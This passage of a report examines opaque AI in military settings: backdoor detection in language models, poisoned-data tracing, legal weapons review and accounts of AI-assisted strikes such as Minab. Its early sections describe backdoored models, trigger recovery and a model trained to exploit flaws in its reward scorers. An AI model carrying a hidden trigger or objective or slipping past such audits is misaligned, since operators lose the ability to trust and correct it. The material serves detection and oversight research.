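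Microsoft's scanner for language models exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes fragments of its training data.
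2. They collect the strings that keep recurring in those fragments.
3. They put each string in front of ordinary requests and watch for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the request, its answers may become unusually predictable, and they may differ sharply from its normal answers.

Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Finding part of the trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft cautions that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the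 same response.

The memorisation idea may also work less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to Harry Potter. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the model's internals. Even though they knew what the backdoor did, they succeeded only on toy examples, not in more realistic settings.

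Finding the part of a network that recognises a trigger does not necessarily help to disable the trigger either. Researchers at Inria, a French institute, trained language models to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. They report in *LLM Forensics* (2026) that some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Other features did control it, and turning those off suppressed the switch.

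People can do some of this work without an automatic detector. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, but it gives an authority a reason to ask for more access than the ability to send prompts.

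### Tracing poisoned data

Unlike these detectors, one built by Shan and colleagues starts from a failure that has already happened, as an accident investigator would. It takes the misclassified input, the model and all the training data, and clusters the data by how they influence the weights. It then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one cluster. If the model still misclassifies the input, the program discards that cluster, since it did not cause the error. It repeats this until only the examples responsible are left.

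In tests on images and malware detection with six kinds of poisoning, more than 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Koh and Liang's influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in one of these tests. On a larger image collection, their calculation had not finished after 15 days.

The program can also partly distinguish a defect from tampering. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so unlearning any large part of that data tends to change the model's answer. If the program cannot clear either of the first two clusters, it rules out poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary mistakes and 400 deceptive inputs for each of five datasets, and the program never identified poisoning as the cause.

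That is an impressive result, but a properly trained model makes those ordinary mistakes anyway. The careless contractor's 400 pictures, by contrast, are a distinct group that together cause a specific error, so the program would presumably trace the error to them just as it would to poisoned data. It can identify which data caused the error but not why somebody mislabelled them.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method works less well when the training data contain far more examples of some categories than of others. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts a failure so that the program blames an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

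### Ten compromised models in a thousand

Suppose an authority screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are compromised. Its detector catches 95% of compromised models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

On average, the detector flags 59 models, of which only 9.5, about 16%, are compromised. An authority that treated every flag as proof would accuse about five innocent developers for each guilty one. The detector is still useful because an unflagged model has only about a 0.05% chance of being compromised, down from 1% before the test.

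For a flag to be right half the time, the authority would need a false-alarm rate just under 1%. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the system, the 16% would rise to about 78%, provided that the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Their independence is doubtful, because a natural trojan that fools one detector may well fool the other.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is not pessimistic. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models, although these are false alarms per prompt rather than per model. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that test is too small to rule out a much higher rate. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13. At a rate of 20%, the authority would flag 198 clean models.

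The result also depends on what share of models are compromised, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 10 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

### Two disputes over intent

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with published weights, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Its code normally had serious flaws in 19% of cases, but in about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. From the outside, this looks like a backdoor, because an apparently irrelevant word makes the output worse.

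CrowdStrike did not determine that anyone had intended it. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and this training gave the sensitive words bad associations that spread to unrelated tasks. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way, from one personality to unrelated answers.

The closest evidence from inside a model comes from Qwen2.5, another Chinese model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored groups of prompts on it, and politically sensitive topics stood out more than any other group. The researchers interpret this as censorship that the developers trained in deliberately, not an accident of the text the model first learned from. Even if the same is true of DeepSeek-R1, that would not settle the dispute, because a developer can deliberately train a model to avoid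 a topic without intending it to write bad code about that topic. To separate the two, investigators would want to see the training examples and rewards, and to compare versions of the model from before and after the political training, but published weights alone do not provide these.

Customers can test the code or choose another model without waiting to learn what DeepSeek intended. They need to know this when deciding whether to trust the company's other products.

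The second dispute is about what a supplier might do in future. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

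The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government on one of them. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security functions that the department considered authorised under the contract. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, as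 Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Anthropic disagreed, pointed to the California ruling and said it was considering further review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also objected, arguing in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

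The majority's words concern what Anthropic might do to Claude and are not a finding that it had tampered with any model. The undetectability theorem gives the Pentagon's fear some technical basis, since a customer who inspects a model cannot always rule out a hidden mechanism. But the same is true of every company that trains models for the military, so the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on the company's conduct in the dispute. Anthropic could reply that it had stated its restrictions openly rather than hiding them in the weights, and inspecting Claude would not have settled this disagreement.

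### What signatures, provenance and logs can establish

Investigators who cannot find evidence of intent in the model's weights can look for it in records of who did what. Three kinds of record can help them, each with a different question.

A developer can sign a model's weights by calculating a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if any weight changes, and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. Before each flight, or after an accident, anyone with the matching public key can check that the installed file is the one the developer signed. A mismatch points to tampering or a loading mistake after approval. The check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

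Data provenance records where each training example came from and who handled it. If a traceback program attributes an error to 400 pictures, provenance can show that they all came from one contractor, which points to the contractor, or that they came from several and passed through the same server, which points to the server. Shan and colleagues stress that these records must be accurate and tamper-resistant, since an attacker who can change the data may also be able to change the records.

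Access logs show who opened or changed the data and the weights, and when. The National Academies recommend that the Air Force apply "zero trust" to its AI systems, which means checking the identity and permissions of every user and program at each step and auditing what they do. These controls should be as strict for training data as for the model, but they cannot cover public data that developers collect. Logs are also weaker against insiders, because an employee with permission to edit labels leaves the same entry whether the edit is honest or not.

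For the evening pictures, investigators might find a matching signature, provenance records that lead to one contractor, and logs showing that a single employee labelled all 400 in one night shift. They would then have ruled out an intruder who altered the finished model, and they would know whom to interview. They would still need an ordinary inquiry, with bank records and witnesses, to determine whether the employee was tired or bribed.

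Records of this kind do not rule out the white-box backdoor, in which the firm follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified training, in which the firm has to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers that the customer supplied or can check. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Verified training also works only when the customer specifies the procedure and the firm just supplies the computers, but a defence ministry that hires a firm for its expertise usually lets the firm choose the procedure.

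## What does opacity do to the approval and investigation of military systems?

Armed forces do not issue one certificate for a learned system, as an aviation authority would. In the United States, officials make at least three separate decisions about a new weapon. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, describe what each one asks:

- A weapons review is a legal examination of whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. The US has carried out these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 now requires them.
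- A policy review under Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, asks whether the weapon meets the Pentagon's own requirements. Senior officials ask this before development and again before fielding.
- Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can actually do and where its limits are.

Testing, legal decisions and policy decisions about a weapon all draw on the same evidence. A lawyer who has to judge whether the weapon can distinguish a tank from a bus relies on the testers' results, so anything that weakens the testing also weakens the legal and policy decisions.

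Many other countries review weapons because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* points out that US reviews are older than the treaty. States also promise not to use unlawful weapons, which implies a responsibility to check new ones.

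Directive 3000.09 deals with opacity more directly. The version the Pentagon issued in January 2023 calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for systems that work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. These requirements may not last. Wood and Hamilton cite a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, as an example of efforts to revise the review requirements for autonomous weapons. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon also set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them.

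### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action. Much of the AI that armed forces use today is decision-support software, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides.

The best-known American example is Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find objects in satellite images, video and radar. The military typically uses it through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff plan strikes in the system by clicking and dragging, and how it can suggest targets and help rank them. The system also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

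Maven does not fire anything, so on its own it falls outside the senior review that an autonomous weapon needs. But if it recommends the wrong building and an officer approves the recommendation, the people inside are in as much danger as if an autonomous weapon had chosen it. The legal position is less clear because Article 36 also covers a "means or method of warfare", which lawyers could read as including targeting software. The rules on attacks apply to the resulting strike in any case.

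Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI across defence, so officials can apply it to a program like Maven without first classifying the program as a weapon. The principles behind the directive require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, but officials must decide what level of understanding is appropriate for each system.

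A rule that covers all AI also depends on someone admitting that a system contains it. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI. None did, although the center itself had counted several hundred. Budget or political worries may partly explain the silence, but people in the field also disagree about what counts as AI.

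### What testers lack

Military testers cannot try every situation, so they test some and infer what happens in between. This works for an aircraft's flight performance because engineers know which physical factors matter, and the same aerodynamics applies to the next aircraft. Porter and colleagues explain that testers have no similar knowledge to rely on when they test decisions, because two systems can make decisions in completely different ways.

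One example is a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road usually has a rise, such as a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge. If so, it will pass every test in that region but drive off the road at a cliff, where the ground falls away. The car has not malfunctioned, because it processes the cliff just as it processed every kerb, but the testers were wrong about what it was detecting.

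Porter and colleagues care more about unpredictable behaviour than about bad behaviour. If commanders know that a vehicle cannot detect cliffs, they can keep it away from cliffs. A system that performs well for reasons nobody predicted should also worry a tester, because the tester's understanding of it must be wrong somewhere.

Military systems are harder to test than systems for road traffic because nobody has pictures of how a war will look before it starts, and some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating such a system like a junior doctor. The military would first approve only its least risky function, under supervision, and have it record what it would have done with the riskier ones. Testers would use those records to decide whether to approve more functions. This produces evidence from realistic conditions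 without letting the system cause the worst harm, but it is slow, and somebody still has to judge whether each hypothetical decision would have been right.

The enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Matviyuk said in an Air Force Times report covering Ukrainian drone makers that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures are old and Maven has probably improved since, but they show that a commander can learn little from a single average, particularly when the opponent can choose when and where to fight.

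An adversary who finds an input that causes errors will try to present it as often as possible, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common within weeks. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how quickly an adversary could learn to exploit a system and how quickly its owners could respond.

Contractors can make a system opaque to testers, whether or not it uses neural networks, by keeping its internals secret for commercial reasons. Porter and colleagues report that this had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes. A buyer can remove this kind of opacity, which Burrell attributed to secrecy, with a contract. Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon acquire rights to the decision software, the processes by which it learns and the data it generates. They also want systems to have built-in recording so that testers can collect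 data from exercises and real missions.

In War on the Rocks (2025), two former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office warned about the risks of fielding software-based systems without rigorous testing and called for new investment in testing staff and tools. They have an attachment to their old office, but its work is the main source of evidence for the other two reviews.

### Retraining faster than officials can review

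Developers have good reason to retrain a model during a war, since recent battlefield data should make it more accurate there. Wood and Hamilton point out that the tests a review requires can take longer than producing the next version.

Suppose developers retrain a model every four weeks, while testing and review take ten. The developers produce 13 versions a year, and officials who handle one at a time can approve about five. The officials cannot catch up by testing only what changed, because retraining can alter a network's behaviour anywhere. By the time they approve a version, two newer ones exist, so a commander has to choose between an approved model and one trained on current data. If the reviewers find a defect, the developers may have to redo every later version built on the defective one.

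Wood and Hamilton want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of coming at the end. They reject simply reviewing less. The advisers would give advice when the company asks for it, but they would add no oversight and could not stop anything.

This would probably help with mistakes that a person can foresee. An adviser could notice in the second month that the training pictures include no ambulances, when that is much easier to fix than at a final review. It would help less with the problem that Wood and Hamilton describe, because an adviser cannot tell from the weights what a retrained network will do on untested inputs, and every version would still need its tests. They acknowledge that their proposal is "no silver bullet".

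Relying on such advice has two other weaknesses. A company can avoid awkward questions by not asking for advice. And an adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon may find it hard to judge it impartially, so the armed forces would want somebody else to do the formal review.

### Can opacity make a weapon unlawful?

Even if testers had enough time, lawyers would still have to decide whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain them. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, discusses this through ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026).

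The main rule is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a method or means that cannot be directed at one. The article does not mention explaining how a weapon works. If a system reliably picks out tanks and ignores buses, its users can direct it at tanks even if nobody knows how it tells them apart, just as nobody can fully explain how a trained soldier recognises a tank.

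Boothby worries that a system may have reached the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. A network that had learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them might select a tractor in a wet field as a target.

He also considers the reply that people make mistakes too, probably more of them as the pace of war increases. He agrees that the comparison is relevant, but thinks others can usually identify, understand and learn from a person's mistake, while they may not be able to do so in time, or at all, when an AI system makes one. He may be too generous to people, who often give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. But an officer can at least answer questions about what she saw and was told.

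The disagreement is about whether the law requires an explanation or a reliable prediction. The treaty's wording fits prediction better. On that reading, opacity alone does not make a weapon unlawful, but a state will find it harder to show that an opaque weapon is lawful, because it has less reason to believe that the test results will hold in other conditions.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. In national policy, they would set a threshold for each type of use, and reviewers would check each system against it. On his scale from zero to ten, most uses of force would need a high score, and a decision on whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten. Since no number of tests can prove that a system never fails, his proposal would in practice rule out opaque systems for any use that needs a ten.

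The same considerations could apply to decision-support software, since Boothby expects weapons reviews to cover it. He thinks a commander who receives such a system from the state may assume it is lawful to use within its stated limits. That is fair to commanders, who cannot audit a neural network in the field, but it leaves most of the responsibility with reviewers and testers.

Boothby writes that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can cause a system to go wrong, including bias, enemy hacking and corrupted software, and test for all of them. If nobody can trace a network's errors, testers could list the general categories of cause but not the specific features that set off a wrong answer. A weapons review also covers only the intended circumstances of use, so a change in those circumstances requires new legal advice. With an opaque system, it may be hard to tell whether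 a change in the weather or the landscape is big enough to require new advice.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars worked with *The Independent* to try to establish whether AI had helped select the target.

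Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said publicly that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

When the reporters asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, because finding no sign of AI in the records means little if they could not show whether anyone had used it.

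Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments, which are mainly meant to establish whether a strike harmed civilians. None of them examined the technology used in choosing the target, so the investigators may never have asked about it.

CENTCOM could have answered the reporters' question without interpreting a neural network. It needed only an entry in the target's file recording whether an algorithm had flagged the car, which version it was, which image it had used and who had confirmed the result. Such a record is feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, now uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label helps an investigator only if staff copy it into the target file when they use the product.

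Even a complete record might have shown that the software was not at fault. If the car was the intended target and Maven had identified it correctly, the mistake was failing to notice or protect a person standing next to it. Investigators would have had reason to examine the network itself only if the record had shown that Maven misidentified the car, and the inquiry never got that far.

### The school in Minab

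On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

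The missiles were almost certainly American. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the military's early assessments pointed to the United States within a week. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) recounts that CENTCOM's commander, Brad Cooper, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

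Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the UN mission also rejected the possibility that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base. If the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, investigators can set aside faults in the missiles' guidance, but they have to explain why the building was on the target list.

The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission attributed this to a reckless failure to verify the target, though he thinks it could have made a more convincing case. The finding concerns what people failed to check and does not depend on whether software had proposed the building as a target.

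### What the Pentagon inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Years before the strike, satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base, along with a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed this, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

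Two other accounts give different reasons why nobody corrected the mistake in time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that staff missed an analyst's note about the site and that the military's systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. The software staff used to prepare the targets had displayed alerts about the need to re-check.

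Both accounts could be true, since the note may have been in one system and the alerts in another, but they call for different fixes. If staff never saw the note, the military should connect its databases. If they saw the alerts and dismissed them, they could dismiss any additional warnings too, so the military would need a rule that blocks a target until someone has re-checked it.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources also said that the Maven Smart System included the site, which was already in the database, among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

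### Was it the software or the people?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology, including AI, was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was probably a common human one. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the strike that month, CENTCOM declined to comment, citing the investigation.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, went further and said that AI would probably not have made this mistake. In their account, people had compiled the target list over decades. Human reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Such a check could have found the new walls, and even an internet search could have found the school.

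Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also blames people, but she blames those who designed the process more than the analysts. She considers outdated data the likely cause and argues that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and more widely. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for half. Starting in 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but it eliminated those positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

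The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that features of AI targeting systems could seriously hamper efforts to find out what went wrong. But it notes that these platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so if Maven did receive outdated data, somebody had failed to configure it properly. That would be a human decision that investigators could look for in the settings.

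News reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two reports describe the same work.

Semafor published Albergotti's article in March, six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Together, the two articles suggest that both sides are partly right. People left a wrong entry in a database, and software quickly passed it to officers who had little time to question it. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but a person can approve a decision without checking anything.

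### Which causes could investigators trace?

An ordinary inquiry can trace most of the reported causes of the Minab strike. A database keeps a history of its entries, so investigators can see who classified the site and when someone last reviewed it. They can look for the analyst's note, check which alerts appeared on whose screen, and interview the people who dismissed them. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That makes the search longer, but each step left a document or a witness, as in the Ariane 5 inquiry.

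Why Maven recommended the site is harder to explain. No public account explains why it selected this building for the first day or how highly it ranked the building, and part of the reason may be in parameters that nobody can read. Investigators could still learn a lot by restoring the software and data as they were on 28 February, changing the entry from "military facility" to "school", and running the recommendation again. If the site disappeared from the list, the wrong entry would be enough to explain why it was there. This test would be possible only if someone had kept an exact copy of the system from that day.

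Judging from the leaks, the military's own decisions have therefore obstructed the search more than the model's opacity has. CNN's sources say that CENTCOM "locked down" the information from the interviews so that only a handful of officers could see it. They also say that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike like this. A US official replied that the independent inquiry had replaced that review and that the two could not run at the same time, which one of CNN's sources disputed.

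CENTCOM received the inquiry's findings in April. In October, Congressman Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date. This secrecy does practical as well as political harm, because officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the findings to avoid the same mistake.

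Minab may also have been an unusually easy case. It began with an error in a database entry that a person could read and correct. When computer vision identifies a target by itself, as Maven does with moving vehicles, there is no such entry. If it misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, investigators with perfect records could establish which image it processed, which version made the mistake and who approved the strike. To find out why it made the mistake, they would have to look inside the network, with the same limited methods available for a missed runway.

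## How does time pressure affect the people who must catch the errors?

When nobody can explain a system's errors, an authority can still approve the system on condition that a person reviews its outputs before anyone acts on them. This assumes that the reviewer can check each output independently of the system and finish before the deadline. Reviewers take longer to check an output when they cannot see how the system produced it, so they can check fewer outputs in the time they have.

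A pilot who hears a landing-gear warning knows which two facts set it off and can check them by looking at the altimeter and the gear lever. An officer who receives a recommendation to strike a building may not know what led to it. The officer then has to identify the building again from the start, using recent pictures, a map and perhaps a call to an analyst, instead of checking only the doubtful step.

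### How many checks fit into an hour?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, 5% of them are wrong, and a full check catches 80% of the wrong ones. If reviewers check everything, 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations get through, or 1% of all recommendations. If they check one in ten, they catch only 4 and let 46 through, or 4.6%. In general, the share still wrong after review is e(1 − cf), where e is the error rate, c is the share of errors that a check catches, and f is the share of recommendations checked.

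If twenty people split 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person gets 50 and has 72 seconds to check each one. The number of errors they catch depends on how long a full check takes.

| Time for a full check | Recommendations checked in an hour | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| 6 minutes | 200 | 42 (4.2%) |
| 12 minutes | 100 | 46 (4.6%) |
| 1 hour | 20 | 49 (4.9%) |

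These numbers are illustrative, but the first two have some basis. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the agency that took over much of Project Maven, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a 20-person team using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven's decisions include dismissing targets, so he was not describing 20 people reviewing 1,000 strikes an hour.

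A team that can check only 100 of 1,000 recommendations could act on those alone, and about one of them would be wrong. But it would lose nine tenths of the output, which is hard to accept if the system was bought for speed. If the team approves the other 900 unread, the log will still contain a human approval for every one. An authority that relies on human review should therefore ask how long a full check takes and how many outputs each reviewer receives. Testers can measure both in an exercise.

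The calculation also assumes that people check just as well when they are in a hurry.

### What a deadline does to reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

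Time pressure generally makes people accept more advice, which can help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Operators in a hurry tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that hurrying helped less when the targets were easy to find.

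The benefit disappears when the aid is poor. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people detect targets in a simulated drone task, and varied both the time available and the reliability of the aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their results improved if it was highly reliable and got worse if it was not. A deadline is thus less dangerous when commanders know how reliable the machine is in the conditions they face. With an opaque system they often don't, because nobody can be sure that the test results apply to those conditions.

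A more recent experiment measured how often people accept bad advice from an AI. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant accepted.

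When the AI's advice appeared together with the question, overreliance was 41% without time pressure and 59% with it. The average score fell only from 77% to 74%, probably because people in a hurry also accepted more of the good advice. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed the rise in overreliance. The score of people who had no AI fell much more under time pressure, from 66% to 51%.

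An earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people who alternated between shifts with and without time pressure, found only a small rise in overreliance, from 51% to 56%, which could have been chance. The rise may have been small because people kept their fast habits after the time pressure ended. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports a similar effect among 72 students using a 95% reliable aid. Those who had learned to comply with the aid in a hurried first session kept complying in a second, even when they had more time to overrule it. An armed force's habits from a fast campaign might therefore persist in slower ones.

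Other tasks give broadly similar results. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises a luggage-screening study in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. They performed worse under the shorter limit, with or without an aid, and those with the aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In another study, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

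Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether they showed the same person. The participants answered, saw the answer of a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and answered again. The system helped most under the 2-second limit. But even with its help, participants did worse on average than the system alone, and its errors lowered their accuracy under every time limit. The evidence for the effect of errors is limited because the system made only two in each block of 26 pairs. A previous experiment by the same team had shown the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

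Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and having less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on it. This may be because people on a deadline tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it is the machine's or their own. The face-matching experiment doesn't quite fit this explanation, since people answered first there too. But the faces had disappeared before they saw the AI's answer, so they could not look again, and after a two-second glimpse many probably had little confidence in their own answer.

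### Do soldiers trust machines more than civilians do?

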